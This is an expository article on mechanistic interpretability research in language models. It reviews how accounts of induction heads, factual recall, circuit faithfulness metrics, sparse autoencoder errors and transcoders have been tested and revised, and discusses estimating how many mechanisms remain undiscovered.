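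Kapl and colleagues also measured how much the loss rose at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens after they removed 9% of the heads. The increase soon levelled off when they removed FV heads, but kept growing through the text when they removed induction heads. This helps explain why the token-loss difference is a poor measure of how much FV heads matter. If removing FV heads raised the loss by 0.3 at both token 50 and token 500, the difference between the two losses wouldn't change, even though the model would be worse at predicting both tokens. If removing induction heads raised the loss by 0.05 at token 50 and 0.20 at token 500, the difference would fall by 0.15, although the total damage would be smaller.

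The grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the conventional one did, both for few-shot learning and for predicting later tokens. For tokens late in the text, induction heads eventually mattered more than FV heads in those two models, while FV heads still mattered more in the conventional model. Kapl and colleagues traced ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads to two heads in its original four layers. An account based on one model may therefore not hold for another with a different training history.

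Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector (FV) heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose, and no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction heads might be a stepping stone to FV heads. Ablating heads in a fully trained model can't test this, because a head that the model no longer needs could have been essential earlier in training.

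Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened in training instead. They trained one 1-billion-parameter model in the usual way and another without counting its errors on tokens that an induction head could have predicted, which made up 31.7% of the training data. The second model developed fewer and weaker induction heads. After 5,000 steps, it continued repeated random sequences correctly only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A third model, trained without counting errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5%, so the number of excluded tokens doesn't explain the drop.

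Yet the model with suppressed copying still learned tasks from examples. On 34 tasks that require the model to produce its own answer, its accuracy averaged 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded these cases, the model with suppressed copying did better than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%. The two models also began to acquire the ability at about the same point in training, and FV heads still developed when copying was suppressed.

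Few-shot learning therefore doesn't seem to require strong induction heads. But the model still had some induction heads, and the main results come from one training run of each kind, so a weaker version of the stepping-stone idea could be true.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the single strongest induction head from each of several small models and tested whether the model could still complete a copied sequence. Compared with 24 random heads, the effect was significant in three models but weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did about as much damage or more. The paper therefore claims only that induction heads contribute to in-context copying, not that attention matters more than the MLP.

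### The divisions within each kind of head

FV heads also turned out to be only part of the explanation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), a study of how models copy meanings as well as words, identifies "concept induction heads" alongside FV heads and reports that removing either kind causes the same drop in translation accuracy. But the two kinds do different jobs. Inserting FV heads' outputs from a different translation prompt changed the language of the model's answer, while inserting concept heads' outputs changed its meaning. From the ablations alone, a researcher might have concluded that both kinds do the same job.

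*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found heads that induction heads depend on. It gave models sequences in which the next token depended on a hidden context, then zeroed the "context matching heads", whose activations reveal which context applies. Predictions became much worse than when it zeroed the same number of random heads, and the induction heads also became worse at finding the right token. Removing only the induction heads would not have revealed the heads that supply them with this information.

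Induction can also involve more than copying a token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a task in which every sum in the examples is one too high, so the model has to learn to add 1 to its answers. Several heads each produce part of this "+1" function, and the paper reports signs of the same mechanism in other models. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) divides few-shot learning differently, into recognising the possible answers and learning which input goes with which answer. It attributes these abilities to different heads.

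These findings concern heads and tasks that the original experiment didn't test, so they don't contradict its result that removing induction heads worsens the token-loss difference.

### Factual recall and editing

Research on factual recall has revised a different inference, from where an intervention restores a fact to where researchers should change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing. They took a prompt about a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and ran the model three times:

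1. They recorded the activations on the normal prompt, which the model completes with "Seattle".
2. They added noise to the tokens naming the Space Needle, so that the model lost the answer.
3. They kept the noise but restored one recorded activation at a time, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

Restoring a component's output tests whether it is sufficient to recover the model's answer, not whether it is necessary. Restoring the output of MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, was especially effective, and Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks store facts. They then rewrote weights in one of the blocks so that the model gave a new answer, which seemed to support their account.

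Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work best where tracing has the largest effect, and found almost no relationship. They could often change a fact by editing a layer that tracing had not singled out, and which layer they edited predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

This finding means that a successful edit is weak evidence about where a fact was stored, and that researchers can't rely on tracing to choose where to edit. Meng and colleagues may still have traced the right place. An edit only has to make the model produce a new answer, and a change in one layer can do that even if the old fact is stored in another.

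Part of the original picture has survived. In his review of the J-space research, published alongside the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda says that when a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", its MLP blocks look up many facts about Jordan as soon as it processes his surname, before it reaches the word "sport". Later parts of the model, he says, then retrieve the relevant fact. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja et al., 2025) reports that some attention heads also store knowledge about how entities are related, so MLP blocks are probably not the only place to look for stored facts.

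Similarly, researchers first described refusal as a single direction in activation space and later found that it has more structure.

### The ambiguity tokens in Qwen

A new tool can also quickly reveal something unexpected. Anthropic gave Nanda an early draft of the J-space paper, and he, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B. By the time he submitted his review, they had found that four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does this mean" and "this sentence", appear in the lens when the model reads ambiguous text.

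The researchers first noticed the tokens in a line about a drummer boy that reads like prose until an unexpected line break suggests a poem or song. The tokens appeared at the break, shortly before "poem" and "song". When the researchers put "A poem:" in front of the line, the tokens largely disappeared. The tokens also appeared in crossword clues, puns and even gibberish, but much less often in Wikipedia articles.

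*Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens*, a fuller account of the work, reports two tests of whether these directions affect behaviour. In the first, the researchers used negative steering, which subtracts a chosen amount of a direction from the activations. They generated 50 responses per prompt and had another language model judge whether each recognised the pun, rhyme or wordplay. Negative steering consistently reduced recognition. Given the remark "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unsteered model explained the pun, while the steered model listed the health benefits of eggs. Random directions had little or no effect, though their strength was also set to the highest value at which the model stayed coherent.

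In the second test, they projected the directions out, and this generally did nothing. Their explanation is that the lens only approximates the direction the model really uses. Let $u$ be the true direction and $v$ the lens vector, both of length one, with $u \cdot v = 0.6$ (an invented figure). If the activation is $10u$, then

$$\text{after projecting out } v: \quad (10u - 6v) \cdot u = 10 - 3.6 = 6.4$$

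$$\text{after subtracting } s \text{ units of } v: \quad (10u - sv) \cdot u = 10 - 0.6s$$

Projection leaves 64% of the signal, while steering with $s$ at about 16.7 removes all of it. But most of $v$ does not lie along $u$, so steering this strongly also pushes the activation more than 13 units in an unrelated direction. Nanda warns of this side effect and says it is hard to rule out that steering breaks something in the model.

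Another possible explanation for the null result is that the model does not need these directions to recognise a pun, and that strong steering pushed the activations past neutral, much as a large dose did in the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues. In that case the directions can influence recognition without being necessary for it. Steering with other words active at the same positions would be a closer control. Nanda's team also chose their prompts because the tokens were prominent in them, so the effect may be weaker on other prompts.

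A similar case shows that a lens reading can point to a real computation even if removing its direction does nothing. When Qwen calculates a least common multiple, the token "gcd" (greatest common divisor) appears in the lens. One way to find the least common multiple is to divide the product of the two numbers by their greatest common divisor. For 27 and 90, that gives 2,430/9, or 270. The lens vector for "gcd" had no causal effect. But when the researchers built separate vectors for particular values of the divisor and used them to replace 9 with 3, they could make the model answer 810, which is 2,430/3.

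After these early successes, they built an automated search for more such tokens and ran it on many kinds of text, including encyclopedia articles, maths problems and conversations. The results disappointed them, because most candidates were predictable from the surrounding words and only a handful passed their checks. They attribute this to the lens's restriction to single tokens, though such representations could also be rarer than they had hoped.

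### How much this record can show

These cases show that a first account can be incomplete even when the ablation behind it was sound. Sometimes the same researchers find the gap, as Wang and colleagues did with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. In other cases, finding it requires a new measure, as it did for few-shot learning, or a new tool like the Jacobian lens.

A list of famous revisions doesn't show how often first accounts need revising, because researchers have more reason to publish a surprising correction than a confirmation. Suppose 20 out of 100 accounts need substantial revision, and other researchers recheck all 100. If they publish 80% of the revisions and 10% of the confirmations, readers will see 16 revisions and 8 confirmations. Two thirds of the published rechecks would then be revisions, although the true rate is one in five. Kapl and colleagues published their confirmation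 as part of a study with a different main question, and many other confirmations may never be published.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Nobody has rechecked most accounts, so an account can go unrevised for years only because no one has tried a better control or a different measure. The number of revised accounts also depends on what counts as a revision. Almost any account will eventually need revising if every newly discovered head counts, but far fewer will turn out to have named the wrong components.

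A planned set of replications gives a fairer picture if the researchers report every result. Nanda's review comes close to this on a small scale, reporting failures as well as successes. His team tried to repeat six of Anthropic's quantitative tests of the lens on Qwen, and he counts three as successes. Two others, on poetry and arithmetic, failed, perhaps because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model. The sixth, on two-step factual questions, was ambiguous because swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda attributes this to the questions being too easy. Six tests of one method on one model are far too few to estimate how often such results replicate in general.

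## How much of a model's behaviour do the known mechanisms explain?

Researchers can measure how much of a behaviour a known mechanism explains by ablating everything else and testing how well the model still performs. Scores are often high for single tasks but much lower for whole models. The single-task scores also depend heavily on how the experimenter runs the test.

### Keeping the circuit and ablating the rest

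Wang and colleagues ran this test on their circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences. They kept its 26 attention heads and replaced the outputs of the other heads with their means. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so 87% of it remained. They left all the MLP blocks running, so the 87% includes anything those blocks contribute.

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit $C$ by three criteria. As before, $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the whole model and $K$ is a set of heads that the experimenter removes.

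| Criterion | What it requires | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone performs about as well as the model | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small |
| Completeness | The circuit still matches the model after both lose the same heads | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every $K$ |
| Minimality | Every head $v$ in the circuit matters, at least once some others are gone | $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ is large for some $K$ |

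The minimality test is meant to exclude parts that do nothing from a circuit. Researchers can remove a set $K$ of other parts before testing a given part, because redundancy can hide its effect. In the OR gate, removing part A from a circuit of A and B doesn't change the score, but removing A after B lowers it by 80 points, so A belongs in the circuit. Every head in the Mary-and-John circuit passed the test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

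The smaller circuit left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the score of the correct name. It came within 0.1 of the full model, which gave it a better faithfulness score than the more complete circuit.

A percentage also needs a floor. If a model answers 90 of 100 two-way questions correctly and the circuit alone answers 70, the circuit seems to keep 78% of the performance. But a model with everything ablated would get 50 right by guessing. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, subtract this floor:

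$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the performance measure and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. In the example, the score is (70 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 50%. Marks and colleagues also use a simpler test of completeness, in which they remove the circuit and apply the same formula to the rest of the model. If the circuit is complete, the rest should score about 0.

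Researchers can also test a circuit by using it to predict mistakes. The Mary-and-John circuit works by detecting which name has already appeared twice, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one to be completed. The model then predicted "John" over "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. Some of the heads also attended to different words on the new sentences, which the original account doesn't cover.

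### How the score depends on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven studies of this kind and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit, changing one methodological choice at a time.

| Choice | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
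| Insert activations from another prompt instead of means | Lower (the difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections) |
| Ablate at every token position, not only where the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Use sentences that name John first instead of Mary | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

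The difference between ablating heads and ablating connections matters most, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a graph with particular connections. When an experimenter ablates only the heads outside the circuit, the heads inside can still communicate through connections that the graph leaves out. Ablating connections therefore tests the graph more closely. A score over 100% means that the isolated circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does. Presumably the graph omits something that normally weakens this effect.

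The order of averaging matters because the model's logit difference is tiny on some prompts. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 98% of the model's, but the percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. In the real data, a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points. The 87% figure is therefore a good description of the average, but many individual sentences score far from it.

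Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose workings are fully known because programmers compiled it from code instead of training it. It calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Inserting activations from another prompt preserves the information, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three found it perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it.

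The same choice arises for the Mary-and-John task. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the model picks the right name. An experimenter who also wants to test how the model determines that a name should come next should use zero ablation.

The score also depends on how large a circuit the researcher accepts. *MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, avoids choosing a single size. It measures faithfulness $f$ for circuits that contain a growing share $k$ of the model's connections, and combines the results in two ways:

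$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk$$

A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 performs better than the model, which raises the CPR but also adds 0.2 to the CMD, where 0 is ideal. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that help a model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including its mistakes.

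*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that in one model, faithfulness on the Mary-and-John task levelled off after 85–90%, and that getting close to 100% took a much larger circuit. A small circuit that scores 87% may therefore leave out many parts that each contribute a little.

The scores are still meaningful despite these problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. This shows that the methods find connections that matter to the behaviour. It is harder to say what fraction of the behaviour those connections account for, or whether they belong to one mechanism.

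### One circuit, several mechanisms

A faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, in one dataset. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must name the object in a given box.

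| Circuit found in Llama-3.1-8B from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed data looks like a good explanation of both tasks, but 98% of its connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who didn't know that the data contained two tasks could have mistaken this circuit for a single mechanism.

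Something similar can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For example, a circuit found from questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. One-way transfer is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other. Even so, a figure such as "87% of the behaviour" may hold only for the kind of sentence in the dataset.

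### Readable circuits that the model may not use

Training models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, is a promising way to get simple circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models and pruned each one to the part it needed for a given task. The resulting circuits were often small enough to understand. The main criticism is that an automatic search for the smallest circuit that performs well can assemble one that the model never used. The method mainly produces new models, although Gao and colleagues report early results suggesting that it could be adapted to explain existing ones. The team's post of the same title adds that sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, so frontier developers are unlikely to adopt them.

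In 2026, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reported a replication on small two-layer models. Sparse models did usually have smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and the circuits looked interpretable. But four further tests suggested that they could misrepresent the original model:

- **A nonsense task.** The author pruned a model to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The pruned model did this with over 95% accuracy using about 30 nodes. The real version of the task, in which the model continues with "she" or "he", needed about 10.
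- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned model it attended equally to every word, and the circuit succeeded by keeping only nodes that respond to names.
- **Changed roles.** One node told questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.
- **Different mistakes.** The author pruned a model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the two names always had opposite genders. The original model also handled pairs of the same gender, with 81% accuracy. Many of the pruned circuits failed on these completely, apparently because they chose the opposite gender to the second name.

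LayerNorm rescaling, which Rushing and Nanda had identified as a cause of self-repair, could also let a few remaining nodes in a pruned model have the effect of many. When the author fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. Fixing it made the circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another, so it doesn't solve the whole problem.

The first reply under the post appears to come from the original team, because it compares the results with "our experiments". The commenter praises the evidence that nodes change roles and doesn't dispute the main conclusion, but is surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, having generally found the opposite. The difference matters because Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, while the replication mostly used zero ablation. The post's author accepts that mean ablation might have given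 more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 more nodes.

Another commenter compared the nonsense result to finding a usable screw in a large enough pile of scrap metal, which wouldn't show that a screw's shape is unrelated to its purpose. This is a fair reply to the nonsense result, but it doesn't explain why nodes changed roles in the real tasks. The criticism applies to the pruning method, though, and doesn't settle whether sparse training makes models easier to understand.

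### Adversarial ablation

A stricter test removes only some of the omitted parts at a time. Suppose part A adds 5 to the score of the correct answer and part B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a circuit that omits both would look faithful, but removing only A lowers the score by 5. A search for small circuits can leave out many such pairs, and it won't detect their effects if it always removes both parts together.

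Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore let an adversary choose which omitted parts to remove, and by how much. If $S$ is the set of parts that supposedly matter on input $x$, the adversary multiplies every other part $i$ by a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and looks for

$$\max_{m_i \in [0,1],\; i \notin S} D\big(M(x),\, M_m(x)\big)$$

where $M_m$ is the altered model and $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predictions differ (0 means they are identical). There are too many combinations to try, so the adversary starts somewhere and adjusts all the $m_i$ in small steps that increase the damage.

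Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a hypothetical method that would fail the stricter test. It invents a separate component for each text in the training data, which reproduces the model's output on that text and does nothing else. Each component would perform perfectly alone on its own text, but together the components would amount to a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the model works. They would fail the test because leaving one text's component switched on would disrupt the output on another.

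They applied the test to a model with 67 million parameters and four layers. They split the weight matrices of its attention heads and MLP blocks into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction from the activations and writes one direction back. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and on average only 205 of them mattered at any one token. They trained the pieces to survive adversarial ablation, with partial success:

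| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

With enough steps, then, the adversary could ruin the output by altering only pieces that the method had marked as unimportant. Some of this damage may not count against the explanation, because an adversary with complete freedom can add up tiny effects from thousands of idle pieces in a way that would almost never happen in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, but they don't know how much robustness a good explanation needs.

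### From one task to the whole model

Even a perfect circuit for one task says little about the rest of what a model does. To cover everything, researchers usually try to rewrite the model's activations in terms of known features, then measure what is left over. For a sparse autoencoder, the leftover is the error term $\epsilon$:

$$h = \underbrace{f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \ldots}_{\text{known features}} + \epsilon$$

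If the error consisted only of features that the SAE hadn't learned yet, making the SAE larger should steadily reduce it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the errors of SAEs for three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A linear prediction from the activation itself explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

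Engels and colleagues then studied the part of the error that the formula couldn't predict, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers, it made up a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as the dictionary grew by orders of magnitude. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed their target less well than SAEs trained on the predictable part did, and their features were slightly harder to interpret. A better way of choosing features from the same dictionary reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They infer that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part does. Some of the remainder may therefore come from the SAE's limitations rather than from concepts it has missed.

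To see how much the error matters, researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how well the model predicts text:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

The percentage of loss recovered can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because ablating a whole layer is so destructive that almost any reconstruction does better. If the loss is 2.71 for the intact model, 3.02 with the reconstruction and 10 with the layer ablated, the reconstruction recovers 96% of the loss that ablation adds.

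A more demanding measure is the share of its training compute that the model had used when it last predicted text this badly. If it reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training compute, the reconstruction recovers 8%. Most of a model's training goes into the final improvements in its loss, so small errors lower this percentage a lot. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) introduced the comparison for GPT-4. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, replacing a single layer's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features produced a model equivalent to one trained with 10% of the compute.

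The 2026 figures from Bushnaq and colleagues cover the attention and MLP weights in every layer instead of a single layer, though in a far smaller model:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The intact model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces in full, the rest weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

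The 82% shows only that the pieces add up to almost the original weights. The 8–27% is the better estimate of how well the method identifies what the model uses on each text. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that comparing these percentages between models assumes that both models' training was about equally efficient. The pieces are also only a starting point, because nobody has worked out how most of them interact.

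### How closely replacement models match

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers proposed another way to trace what a model does on any prompt. They replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the blocks using interpretable features. They then drew attribution graphs, which show how these features influence one another and the output. With the largest transcoder, the modified model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' summary of the paper.

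This doesn't mean that the graphs explain half of the model's behaviour, because two models can agree on the next token for different reasons, and many tokens are easy to predict. The graphs also usually come from a local version of the replacement, which Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes from the full one. The local version adds the transcoder's error back in at every layer, which preserves the original MLP outputs on the prompt being studied. It therefore always agrees with the model on that prompt, and any mechanism the transcoder missed is hidden in the error.

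A transcoder can also match the output but get the steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced calculations that took several steps with a sum of one-step calculations. If a model were asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, this would be like linking "the country whose capital is Paris" directly to "euro" and leaving out France.

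No later figure directly replaces the 50%, because newer work uses different models and measures. In the closest comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders for their own small model and replaced all four MLP blocks with them. For a given number of active parts, their method raised the loss less than the transcoders did. This advantage disappeared when they trained both on the same objective, so part of it came from the difference in objectives.

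### Why a share of variance isn't a share of function

An SAE that misses 20% of an activation's variance may miss more or less than 20% of the model's behaviour. Variance measures how much the activation changes across inputs, in any direction, but the activation's effect on behaviour depends on which directions later layers use.

Suppose an activation has two independent parts. The first, $a$, is +10 or −10, and the second, $b$, is +1 or −1. Their variances are 100 and 1, so $a$ accounts for 99% of the total. If the next layer computes

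$$y = 0 \cdot a + 1 \cdot b$$

then the output depends entirely on $b$. A tool that captures only $a$ explains 99% of the variance and none of the function, while one that captures only $b$ explains 1% of the variance and all of the function.

Real models can come close to this for particular tasks. In the J-space swaps, the part of a concept with 10–15% of its variance had more than twice the effect of the rest. Marks and colleagues found something similar in how models choose between "is" and "are". When they removed just a few SAE features and left every SAE error in place, the models lost the ability. The errors contained whatever the SAEs had failed to explain, and that wasn't enough to do the task.

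But when Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, performance fell sharply, however many features they kept. This fits the earlier distinction between a mechanism and an enabling condition. The errors may carry something that many tasks need without containing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

Other evidence suggests that variance is a reasonable guide to importance when averaged over ordinary text. Engels and colleagues separately restored the predictable and nonlinear parts of the SAE error at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each part improved the loss roughly in proportion to its size. Neither was mostly harmless noise, so a large error does suggest that the SAE is missing something the model uses.

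The size of the unexplained remainder does not show how many mechanisms it involves. If leaving out the remainder raises the model's loss by 0.3, the increase could come from one broad mechanism that affects every token, from 300 narrow ones that each add 0.001, or from known mechanisms that the SAE represents slightly inaccurately.

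## Can the number of undiscovered mechanisms be estimated?

Nobody can yet reliably estimate how many mechanisms in a language model remain undiscovered. Researchers would need to agree on a unit to count and know how likely their search methods are to find a mechanism of a given kind if it exists. They can easily apply the formulas ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed, but the results depend so heavily on the unit and the search method that they reveal little about the model itself.

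### What counts as one mechanism?

The circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences has 26 attention heads, which carry out three steps of one task. A researcher could reasonably count it as one mechanism or three, or might count each head. Across a whole model, such choices could change the total number of mechanisms by orders of magnitude.

SAE features look like a more natural unit, but the researcher chooses the number of features before training the SAE. A larger SAE often splits one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

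In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its units can be divided further.

One test of whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete is to add features to it from a larger SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now represents it twice. The test was run on eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and on two SAEs for a larger model.

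Of the 1,536 features in the larger sparse autoencoder (SAE), 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller, 768-feature SAE, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. The other 879 largely repeated what the smaller SAE's features covered, in a finer or recombined form. A count based on the smaller SAE would therefore be too low, and one based on the larger SAE would include some things more than once.

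Recombination happens because SAE training rewards using few features at a time. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one for the blue square. The larger SAE has three more features, but the network still represents the same three colours and three shapes.

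Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The first had 49,152 features, and the second described each of them with about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein divided into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the entries, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the 2,304 entries explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so they can't simply replace the original 49,152.

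Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set, and they advise researchers to pick a size that suits the task. They don't rule out that canonical units exist and that another method could find them.

Even a canonical list of features wouldn't be a list of mechanisms. A feature for France could be part of separate mechanisms for answering questions about capitals, currencies and languages, each of which would also use many other features.

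### Formulas for unseen species

Suppose that researchers did agree on a unit. They could then borrow a method called capture-recapture. An ecologist catches $n_1$ fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. In a later catch of $n_2$ fish, $m$ have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, marked fish should be about as common in it as in the whole lake:

$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}, \quad \text{so} \quad N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

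Suppose two searches of a neural network find 1,000 features each, and 300 features appear in both. The formula gives a total of 1,000 × 1,000 / 300, or about 3,333 features. The searches found 1,700 different features between them, which leaves about 1,633 undiscovered.

Other estimators need only one survey, provided that it records how often each species turned up. Let $n$ be the number of observations, $f_1$ the number of species seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. The Good-Turing estimator, which came out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking with the statistician I. J. Good, gives the chance that the next observation is of a new species. Chao1, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984, gives a lower bound on how many species the survey missed:

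$$\text{chance of a new species} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad \text{unseen species} \gtrsim \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

The two estimates measure different quantities. If a researcher could record 10,000 occasions on which a model used some mechanism, she might find 400 different mechanisms, of which 120 appeared once and 40 appeared twice. The estimated chance that the next occasion involves a new mechanism would be 120/10,000, or 1.2%. The Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen mechanisms would be 120²/(2 × 40), or at least 180. The known mechanisms would therefore account for nearly 99% of use, even though almost a third of all the mechanisms had not been found.

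### How much do two searches overlap?

The closest thing to real capture-recapture data comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. If SAEs uncovered a fixed list of features, both SAEs in a pair should have found mostly the same ones.

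An SAE's features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature with a unique partner in the other SAE and maximizes the average similarity. Each feature has one direction for detecting it in an activation and another for writing it into the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both directions gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions).

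| Model | Features in each SAE | Shared between two seeds | Total implied by capture-recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | about 33,000 | 42% | about 78,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% | about 437,000 |

The last column is an illustration, because Paulo and Belrose don't use a species estimator. Their other results suggest they were right not to use one.

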